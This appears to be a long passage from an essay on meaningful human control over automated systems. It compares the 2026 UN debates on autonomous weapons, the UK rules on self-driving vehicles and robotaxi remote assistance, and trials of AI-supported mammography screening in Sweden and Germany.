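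Judgement also differs from control, because a commander can finish judging before launch. She may study a target for an hour, weigh the danger to a nearby village and give the order, knowing that she cannot call the weapon back. She has exercised judgement, but many people would hesitate to say that she controls the weapon in flight. The directive's phrase requires only judgement, the campaigners' phrase only control, and the UN draft both.

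The directive names commanders and operators, while the other two formulas mention only a "human". It also specifies that the judgement is about "the use of force", though that phrase can cover a whole campaign as well as a single attack. The clause sets a requirement for the weapon's design, so a weapon that allows its operator to exercise judgement satisfies it even if a tired officer launches the weapon without thinking. A state therefore needs other rules to govern the officer's conduct.

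Hepworth and colleagues connect the UN group's move to "context-appropriate" with the failure to reach consensus on meaningful human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, asked delegations what they were conceding and whether the new term meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that he later moved the term from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about duties specific to these weapons. Campaigners kept the older phrase, and in March 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* again made meaningful human control a condition of meaningful accountability.

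### What states agreed in 2026

At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegations argued about word order. The July draft required "human judgement and control", and the chair proposed "control and human judgment". The speeches are in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript with no official status. Israel's delegate supported the change, saying the old order led readers to think of ongoing human control over a system in operation. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. The British delegate replied that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls a weapon might need.

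In the new word order, "human" describes only the judgement, so a geographical limit in the software could count as control even when nobody is watching. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. The chair's proposal also moved "context" from the main phrase to the next paragraph, among the factors that bear on human judgement.

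The group adopted its non-binding report by consensus. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Turkey joined the consensus but stated, in a United Nations transcript, its understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Austria later complained at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to a treaty, and The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United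 States had sought flexibility on human judgement in particular.

The treaty's Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended early on the 21st. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed that states start negotiating rules on these weapons. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that this effort fell short. States instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A treaty is still possible, but states have not committed to one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and pointed out that the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations.

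### From objective to strike

Ekelhof argued in 2019 that control over an attack is spread across the whole targeting process. The final operator therefore has only part of it. NATO doctrine divides planned targeting into six phases, and an invented operation shows who decides what in each.

Suppose a coalition wants to land transport aircraft at an airfield within range of enemy missiles. Its governments have already decided to join the war and have set limits on what their forces may attack. In the first phase, the commander sets the objective of making it safe for aircraft to land by Friday. Intelligence analysts then identify an obstacle, a mobile radar that guides the missiles. They note a school 400 metres from it and propose the radar as a target. A legal adviser considers whether the coalition may lawfully attack the radar.

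In the third phase, weapons specialists compare ways of disabling the radar and estimate how far a bomb's blast would reach. They may recommend jamming the radar instead. The commander decides whether to attack and, if so, assigns the job to a unit. The unit plans the route and the time of day, and a pilot flies the mission and releases the bomb. Afterwards, analysts judge whether the radar still works, and the commander decides whether to attack again.

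The pilot is a gate, since no bomb falls unless she releases it. But if she releases it from many kilometres away, aimed at coordinates she received before take-off, she may never see the radar. She can check that she entered the coordinates correctly, and she can turn back if someone warns her about civilians, but she probably won't find out if an analyst mistook a weather station for the radar two days earlier. An inquiry that asked only whether a human had released the bomb would find that one had, and would miss the analyst's mistake.

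British negotiators in Geneva similarly warned that focusing narrowly on one point in a weapon's life cycle could leave out controls that help forces act lawfully. The draft at that time also looked beyond the operator, listing oversight by a "responsible chain of command" among the components of human control, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

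Ekelhof argues convincingly about where to look for control, but doesn't show that there is enough of it. When six groups of people share control, each may assume that another has checked. For example, the analysts may rely on the pilot to notice children near the radar, while the pilot assumes that the planners chose a time when the school is empty. Some duties also can't be fulfilled in advance. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, so the commander's careful work on Tuesday can't replace checking the site on Thursday.

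How much a force loses by replacing the pilot with an autonomous weapon therefore depends on what the pilot could have noticed. It loses little if the radar stands alone in a desert and she would have bombed it from behind a hill, but a good deal if the radar is on a lorry in a town and she would have watched it on a screen until the last moment.

### Five patterns of control

Van Diggelen and colleagues draw on research into how people operate machines to try to turn meaningful human control into requirements that engineers can build to and test. In their view, control is meaningful only if people have the mental capacity to exercise it and the machine behaves predictably enough where they use it. They describe five arrangements, or team design patterns, that can meet this standard under different conditions.

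| Pattern | Who exercises control, and when | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | One operator, during the task | A reliable link, enough time to react and an accurate picture of the situation | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time control | Several people, during the task | The same, with good enough communication for the team to have the full picture together | The Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft |
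| Prior control | A person who gives precise instructions hours or days ahead | A predictable environment and the ability to foresee every morally important situation | The Harpy, which attacks radars |
| Goal-based control | A person who sets a goal beforehand and leaves the actions to the machine | The same foresight, and an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions | The drones in the film *Slaughterbots*, which fail the test |
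| Human-machine teaming | People and machines, who work together and communicate when they need to | Justified trust, which takes time to build, and machines with team skills that do not yet exist | Two soldiers and two robots searching a house |

The crew of a Reaper drone is a small-scale example of what Ekelhof found in targeting as a whole. The pilot and sensor operator sit together at a ground station, often with support from a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. None of them needs to know everything, as long as they know enough between them and talk to one another.

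*Slaughterbots* (2017) is a fictional film in which tiny drones hunt people down from photographs of their faces. Van Diggelen and colleagues think an operator could hardly predict how such a drone would handle bystanders, lookalikes, or a face half in shadow. They also reject the defence that the operator may rely on the manufacturer or a certification agency, because neither knows the circumstances of a particular attack.

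Van Diggelen and colleagues regard no pattern as inherently better than the others, but they want a compelling reason before anyone moves down the table, since each step makes a system harder to design and test and makes it harder to say who is responsible. Poor radio links, the need for radio silence, the speed of events or a large number of machines can be such a reason. Unpredictable surroundings and high risk favour the simpler patterns. They admit that their selection of patterns may seem somewhat arbitrary. Control can apply to actions, goals or joint activity, and there are three options each for its timing and for who is in control, which makes 27 combinations. They chose the five that matter most in the debate about weapons.

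The coalition's radar illustrates prior control. Suppose the enemy jams radio signals around the airfield, so nobody can steer a drone there or call one back. This rules out the first two patterns. The unit considers a weapon like the Harpy. A person gives it the signature of a type of radar, and it then searches for up to two hours and attacks a match without further instructions. The UN group would still count it as an autonomous weapon, since the group's chair recorded that a weapon that picks its own targets from a category remains within the group's characterisation.

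The planners now need to know whether, in the two hours after launch, another radar with that signature might be switched on in the search area or people might gather near their target. They also need to know how old their information could be. If the last photograph was taken half an hour before launch, it could be two and a half hours old by the time of the strike. A crew that needs 20 minutes to pack up a mobile radar could by then be operating it beside the school.

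Over an empty desert, the planners might accept that risk. Near the school, they could look for a weapon with a shorter search time. One that stops searching after 30 minutes would act on information no more than an hour old, though the radar could still move in that time. They could also restrict the search to an area well away from the school, or wait until the school is closed. If none of this is possible, the conditions for prior control do not hold, and the unit should either use a weapon that someone can watch or leave the radar alone. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that the Harpy's designers limited its search time to make foresight easier, and that the weapon isn't meant for cities.

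They give a similar example, in which an operator programs a drone to photograph a village from a route that avoids its sacred buildings. She has made the moral decision in advance and, if the village is as she expected, has exercised meaningful control. If the drone meets an unforeseen funeral procession, she may have lost control. This makes control depend partly on luck, because two operators could prepare equally well and give identical instructions, but only one of their drones might meet a procession.

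For someone who has to approve a mission beforehand, a better test of control is what the planners could reasonably have expected. Under that test, the officer who meets the funeral exercised as much control as the other officer, unless she could have learned of it by asking in the village. Singapore's delegate made a related point in Geneva when she defended the word "anticipated" on the ground that humanitarian law is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction.

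### Command instead of control

Hepworth and three colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They think "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them in detail. As machines become more capable and each soldier becomes responsible for more of them, the soldier's role would become closer to a commander's, and that assumption would restrict what armed forces can do with the machines. Hussein Abbass, one of Hepworth's co-authors, also co-wrote the paper on design patterns.

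Armed forces already distinguish command from control. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, describes command in terms of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Many Western forces also claim to practise mission command, an approach with roots in the Prussian army. A leader explains the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risk she will accept, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result.

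In the airfield example, a commander might tell a group of drones to keep the landing path safe until Friday. She would also assign roles, forbid attacks within 500 metres of the school, and follow events closely enough to change her orders. These steps match the four functions of mission command that Hepworth and colleagues list: setting intent, defining roles, imposing constraints and monitoring progress. For a commander with dozens of drones and a poor radio link, this may be more realistic than promising to supervise each one.

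The new term risks loosening the requirement, because a commander can hold authority over an operation and accept the blame for it without knowing what a particular drone is about to attack. Mission command also depends on qualities in subordinates that machines may lack. A lieutenant can ask what an order means, refuse an unlawful one, and stand trial for what she does. She will usually understand that "keep the landing path safe" does not permit an attack on a farmer who has climbed a hill with binoculars. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, and several times answer "Yes and No" when assessing whether machines can meet the principles of mission command.

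The design patterns also make their complaint about micromanagement less persuasive. Van Diggelen and colleagues count a weapon that flies for two hours without any contact as being under meaningful human control, given the right conditions. The philosophical account based on tracking and tracing does not require anyone to steer the machine either. So the older term already allows delegation, and the new one mainly shifts the emphasis from what the machine does to who is in charge of it. That helps a military organisation assign responsibility, but the commander's name on the order is poor evidence that she could foresee the attack. The pattern for goal-based control also requires her to understand how the drones will interpret her goal, and van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so for an instruction as broad as "win the battle".

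### How much "context-appropriate" permits

Supporters of flexible wording can cite operations where close human control is impossible. In September, delegates discussed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected with the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. A uniform duty would either prohibit such defences or add an operator who only presses a button when told to.

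In Canada's description of how the flexible version could work, a person first judges what needs to happen for an attack to be lawful. That judgement then determines how much control is required and whether someone exercises it directly or indirectly, before or during the attack. The ICRC reads the law as requiring people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Although it wants a binding treaty, it does not insist on direct control over the weapon itself.

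A state could describe almost any arrangement as appropriate to its context. Bangladesh feared that control exercised "indirectly" could become merely remote or procedural. It also objected that the phrases introducing the draft's safeguards, such as "can limit" and "taking into account", could turn duties into options. These fears were reasonable, since Canada said in the same debate that it did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations, and Russia later argued that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. A state that reviews its own weapons also has no supervisor comparable to the regulator who could reject the insurer's 96 seconds in the earlier example.

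The ICRC would make the questions compulsory but let the answers vary. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the July draft's practical measures for human judgement and control at their existing level of detail. At the September session, the ICRC's delegate pointed out that the measures were already general. They set no maximum area or time, and some required only that a user "can" do certain things. She warned that the measures would become meaningless if states could also treat them as optional.

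This seems the better use of the word "context". A force defending a ship against missiles and a force hunting a radar near a school would both have to state how long the weapon may search, over what area and for what kind of target. The first might specify a few seconds and a patch of open sea. If the second specified two hours and the whole district, other people would at least have definite limits to object to.

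Some limits should probably not vary. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus may be a military target at launch but no longer one when the weapon finds it, whereas a tank remains a military vehicle. The December 2025 draft included the restriction, but the July version did not.

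## Self-driving vehicles and remote operation

Much of the argument about weapons comes from a fear of machines that act without people, but many officials in road transport see such machines as the aim. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, contrasted the American directive on weapons with the Department of Transportation's 2018 guidance, which no longer assumed that a vehicle needs human control. Automated driving has since put people in unfamiliar positions, such as sitting behind the wheel without driving, or working on another continent and responding to a car's requests for guidance. "Human in the loop" could describe almost all of these positions, but engineers and lawmakers have instead named each one and assigned it duties.

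### Roles in the engineering standard

The J3016 standard from SAE International, an engineers' association, is best known for its levels of driving automation, but it also sorts people into roles. FAME's *User* (2025), an entry in a European glossary based on the standard's 2021 edition, lists five: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, remote assistant and dispatcher (who sends out a driverless vehicle). The roles do not overlap, though one person may hold several in turn during a trip.

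A driver does some or all of the driving in real time. A remote driver does this from outside the vehicle, over a data link. People who have to supervise a car that steers and brakes by itself are also drivers. They must take over "immediately" when needed, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*.

A fallback-ready user sits in a car that does all the driving but may issue a request to take over. According to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), this person must be qualified and able to drive, and receptive to the car's requests and to evident failures. She doesn't have to watch the road, and she becomes a driver when she takes over. In an earlier edition of SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the car keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after it issues a request.

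Passengers in a driverless vehicle take no part in driving it. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice. Britain's standards body, BSI (2023), distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving because the vehicle's own system still performs the whole driving task. That system must therefore keep the vehicle safe while waiting for the assistant's answer.

J3016 does not settle who is liable, and legislatures have given different answers. *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary, records that Florida's traffic code treats the driving system as the vehicle's operator. Texas does too, but generally issues the ticket to the vehicle's owner or to the company authorised to run it commercially, so an owner could be ticketed for a turn her driverless car made while she was asleep in the back.

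### Roles in British law

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* ties the roles to liability more closely. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that is safe only because someone is ready to take the wheel fails this test, and that person is still its driver. Similarly, BSI's definition of remote driving includes watching the road in order to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention.

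In many other settings, people would call this watcher "on the loop" and the work "oversight". The British rule is stricter and, I think, harder to exploit, because a carmaker cannot sell a car as self-driving if it relies on the owner to catch the car's mistakes.

If a car passes the test but still needs someone on board, that person becomes the user-in-charge when the self-driving feature is on. According to the UK government's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, she must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. She may watch a film on the built-in screen, which switches off when the car needs her, but she may not use her phone. The UK Parliament gave her immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives.

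A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for the driving instead. It must have a good reputation and enough money, and regulators can penalise it or withdraw the car's authorisation. People hurt by a car that was driving itself can claim from its insurer, which may then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

When the user-in-charge needs to take over driving, the car issues a transition demand, which gives her a set period to take control. The period must be long enough for her to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends, and must deal safely with the situation if she does nothing. Once the period ends, she loses her immunity even if she has not touched the wheel, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response. In court, she would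 have to prove that the period had not ended, so she may depend on the car's record of when it issued the demand.

A journey with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed no-user-in-charge operator, a company generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Anyone who uses a vehicle with neither a person in a position to control it nor a licensed operator commits an offence, which can carry life imprisonment if someone dies. The Act counts a journey as "overseen" if the operator is subject to licensing requirements for it, but regulations that ministers have yet to make will determine whether anyone has to watch the car and how fast staff must respond. Ministers aim to have secondary legislation by the second half of 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

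### Ten seconds on a motorway

The Act does not fix the length of the transition period. The usual benchmark is a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which requires at least ten seconds. Whether that is enough depends on how long people take to resume control.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report that the meta-analysis covered 520 cases, with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and averages in individual cases ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In their own review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues count takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent.

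Suppose a car is moving at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour) in heavy motorway traffic while its user-in-charge reads the news on the built-in screen. Ahead, emergency workers are directing all traffic to the exit because of a crash, an example from FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025). The car cannot follow their signals, so it prompts her to take over.

| Time since the request | Distance travelled | What happens |
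|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 metres | The car sounds a warning and the screen goes dark |
| 2.7 seconds | 41 metres | An average driver in the meta-analysis first steers or brakes |
| 4.3 seconds | 65 metres | An average older driver who was reading does so, in a 2018 experiment |
| 8.0 seconds | 120 metres | A driver two standard deviations slower than that older average does so |
| 10 seconds | 150 metres | The period ends, and the car starts to bring itself to a safe stop if nobody has taken over |
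| 19.8 seconds | 297 metres | The average driver in the slowest case of the meta-analysis first steers or brakes |

If she takes control after four seconds, she becomes the driver at that point. She still has a defence if something the car did earlier leads to an offence that a careful and competent driver could not have avoided. If she does nothing, she becomes answerable at ten seconds.

Ten seconds may not be enough, even though the average response time is 2.7 seconds, because a first touch of the brake does not show that a driver understands what is going on. She still has to see the emergency workers, work out what they want, and check the lane beside her. Some people also need far longer than the average. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, so the short average may partly reflect the short deadlines in the experiments.

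If the same car allowed only two seconds, it would travel about 11 metres past the deadline before an average driver first touched the controls, even though the driver and the controls were the same as before. A manufacturer could truthfully claim in both cases that a person "can intervene", so the claim is not useful unless the manufacturer also states how much time the driver has and shows that people can respond within it.

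Liang and colleagues found that results improve when drivers get more time than they need, but worsen when the period is too long, partly because a very early request can look like a false alarm. They suggest that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. For the older reader, that might mean 4.3 seconds plus another five. This seems sensible for safety but awkward for the law, because the moment she becomes liable would depend on a prediction she cannot see. A countdown on the screen would at least show her when that moment comes.

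The British government asked for views on a minimum handover period and on whether demands should vary with the user. Its draft safety principles of June 2026 do not cover the handover, which the government's *Automated Vehicles* leaves to other rules. The UN's draft of a wider regulation on automated driving also set no minimum. It let manufacturers choose their own figure, as the insurer did with its 96 seconds, but required them to justify it in a safety case.

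### Tempe and the moral crumple zone

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. Federal investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

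The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The term fits Vasquez only in part. She had more than minimal control, because she had a working brake pedal and might well have prevented the death if she had been watching. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job Bainbridge warned about 35 years earlier. A company that designs such a job should expect lapses, and convicting the operator does not improve the design.

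A British user-in-charge has better protection than Vasquez had, because she may look away from the road and someone else is responsible for the driving. But that protection depends on the transition period being long enough for her to take over. If regulators accepted a period too short for many people, she would take the blame for a crash after it ended, even if she had little chance of preventing it.

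### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Robotaxis have no one at the wheel, but the companies that run them employ people who help remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these workers. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described the workers as "human overseers", but most of what the companies disclosed does not fit that description.

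Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They wait in a pool, answer a request from one car, and return to the pool for the next. Tesla told Senator Markey that requests enter a queue and that staff cannot connect to a car at will. Such workers are not overseers in Baum and Laux's sense because they are in no position to notice a problem that the car has missed. Zoox, however, told Markey that its team monitors the fleet, though its staff are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help.

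Remote staff handle questions that range from trivial to serious. A Waymo assistant may check whether a car is clean or empty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls stops, proposes a plan, and waits for an agent to approve it or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past a blockage. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, gave an unusual road closure as an example of a situation that remote staff handle. In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6 per cent, which suggests that the work changes quickly as the software improves.

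All seven companies said that the driving system makes the final decision and can reject bad advice. Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10. Specially trained Waymo staff can use a tool to prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

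Auditors can check a company's practice against these definitions. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD examined whether Waymo's staff were assisting or driving, and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance.

However, giving the car final authority protects less against a remote assistant's mistakes than it seems to. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But if it asks what a sign or signal means because it cannot tell, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The remote assistant then in effect makes the decision, even if the company formally gives the car final authority.

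In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. He is right about the second point, but calling every assistant a driver would obscure a useful distinction. Someone who steers over a data link needs nearly live video, while someone who responds to a stationary car's request for help can take several seconds.

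Markey's report overlooks this by focusing on transmission delays. Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters if the exchange takes several seconds and the car keeps driving safely in the meantime. Delay matters more for remote driving. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, a delay that Markey's office cites as potentially dangerous. Tesla, the company that permits remote driving, did not disclose its delay.

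The companies said much less about workload. All seven refused to say how often their cars request help. Waymo also withheld its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, although it published that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000. That makes roughly 43 cars for each assistant, or fewer if many of the cars are parked. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

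Waymo assesses its remote assistants on accuracy and speed, and immediately suspends their certification for mistakes until they retrain. These rules may keep standards high, but they also press assistants to answer quickly and leave them with the consequences if a hurried answer is wrong, which creates a small moral crumple zone. A court could infer from the title "remote assistant" that the worker was not driving, but not whether she had time to look properly.

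The British government has asked what should determine how many vehicles one assistant may support. A fixed maximum would be easy to enforce but would give little indication of how long cars would wait when many need help at once. Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a city and 300 cars ask for advice at the same time. If 70 assistants are all free and each answer takes 20 seconds, the last cars wait 100 seconds, perhaps in the middle of a junction. A regulator could instead set the longest time a car may wait for an answer during such a surge, and require the operator to show that it has enough staff to meet that limit.

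## Reading mammograms and other medical images

A radiologist who reads screening mammograms (X-rays used to check for breast cancer, mostly in women without symptoms) can study a still image without a ten-second deadline. Her control depends more on which images reach her and whether she sees the software's assessment before or after she forms her own. A hospital can truthfully claim a "radiologist in the loop" under several arrangements that differ on both points.

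European screening programmes normally use double reading. In Germany, two radiologists read every examination independently. If either finds something suspicious, they meet a head radiologist at a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported about six cancers per 1,000 women at 12 German sites, so radiologists spend most of their time on images that show no cancer. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists, and software could take over some of this reading.

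### Four workflows

| Workflow | Which images a human sees | In what order | Whose reading prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | All of them, but one radiologist reads each instead of two | The radiologist and the software read separately | If either flags the case, radiologists decide together at a consensus meeting |
| AI sorts cases into single or double reading | All of them, but only high-risk cases get two radiologists | The software scores the case, then a radiologist reads it | The radiologists' |
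| AI clears normal cases and refers the rest | Only the cases that the software does not clear | The software reads first | The software's for cleared cases, the radiologists' for the others |
| AI as a safety net | All of them | The radiologist reads first, and a warning appears if she finds nothing but the software rates the case as highly suspicious | The radiologist's, after she has looked again |

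These differences matter most when the software is wrong. Suppose a mammogram shows a faint tumour and the software rates the image as harmless. If the software is the second reader, one radiologist examines the image without knowing the rating, and the tumour is missed unless she spots it. If the software sorts cases, one radiologist also examines the image, but she may already know that the rating is low. If it clears normal cases, no radiologist examines the image. If it is a safety net, two radiologists read the image as before and no warning appears, so the patient is no worse off unless the radiologists have come to rely on the warnings.

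The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested the second-reader arrangement. Two radiologists and the software read every examination, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists could not see the software's results. This allowed the researchers to compare one radiologist plus the software with two radiologists, and according to Eisemann and colleagues, the radiologist with the software found 4 per cent more cancers and recalled 4 per cent fewer women. The software could send a case to the consensus meeting, but only the radiologists there could recall a woman.

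In screening for diabetic eye disease, software already clears patients without a specialist. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which such a system detected 87.2 per cent of cases and cleared 90.7 per cent of the people without the disease.

Baum and Laux would call the radiologist a gate in the other three workflows, because no woman gets a result until a radiologist has read her images. When software clears images alone, people control those results only in advance, mainly by choosing the threshold score below which it may clear an image. Choosing this threshold once is not enough, because live images can differ from the earlier test images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that they differed enough to require a new threshold in a trial run of Google's mammography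 software at 12 British sites.

### Sorting cases in Sweden

The largest randomised test of any of these workflows is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.2 per cent of examinations scored 10, so about 92 per cent of the women in this group had one reader instead of two.

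Radiologists could see the score in their worklist from the start, so they began each reading with a hint about how worried to be. The software also marked suspicious spots, but these marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were instructed to turn them on only at the end of a reading.

The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44 per cent fewer than the control group's 109,692. Radiologists found 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They recalled 1,110 women with the software and 1,027 without it, but false alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765.

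Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, so finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

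A difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. But the trial only had to show that AI support was no more than 20 per cent worse, and the least favourable value in the 95 per cent confidence interval was 18 per cent worse, so it passed. Screening with the software detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers found by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

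The radiologists often overruled the software. It marked 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall all of these women except where the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 per cent. Recalling the other 400 would have raised the total number of recalls by about a third. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that it is important for radiologists to have the final decision. It shows that the radiologists could overrule the software and did, but whether they did so well depends on how many of those 400 women had cancer.

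### Tags and warnings in Germany

The German study, PRAIM, was much larger but not randomised. From July 2021 to February 2023, 119 radiologists decided for each examination whether to use software from Vara, whose staff were also part of the research team. Of the 461,818 women in the analysis, 260,739 were in the AI group, meaning at least one of their two radiologists used the software. For more than half of this group, only one did.

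The software put a "normal" tag on examinations it rated as clearly harmless and provided a safety net for the most suspicious ones. Radiologists still read every image, so the tag alone did not clear anyone.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without it. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so more than half of the apparent gain in detection comes from the adjustment. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose which program to use. Some read all the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old program for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first could not enlarge all four pictures at once. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group.

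Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the habit with statistical weights and found no sign of remaining bias when they tested the method on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. That is reassuring, but MASAI needed no such correction because it assigned women to AI support at random. PRAIM's 2025 results also do not include interval cancers.

PRAIM did not directly measure how much work the software saved. Two radiologists read each examination in both groups, and the researchers could time only the radiologists who used the software. These radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged "normal", 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor a warning, and 99 seconds on one that triggered the safety net. The "normal" tag may have made them hurry, but the tagged images were probably also easier to read.

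The safety net makes it easier to see how radiologists responded to the software's advice, because the program recorded a negative reading before it showed the warning. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although in a double-reading programme the other radiologist might have caught some. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and only follow-up over two or three years can show how often they were right.

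### Where a good result comes from

Both studies are good evidence for the workflows they tested but weaker evidence of human control. Suppose a radiologist agrees with the software every time. If the software is better than she is, her programme will find more cancers after buying it, even though she contributes only a signature, like the claims handler with her 300 letters.

The software alone might account for much of any improvement. In the retrospective part of the British study, Google's system identified 54.1 per cent of cancers, including those that appeared over the next 39 months, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader.

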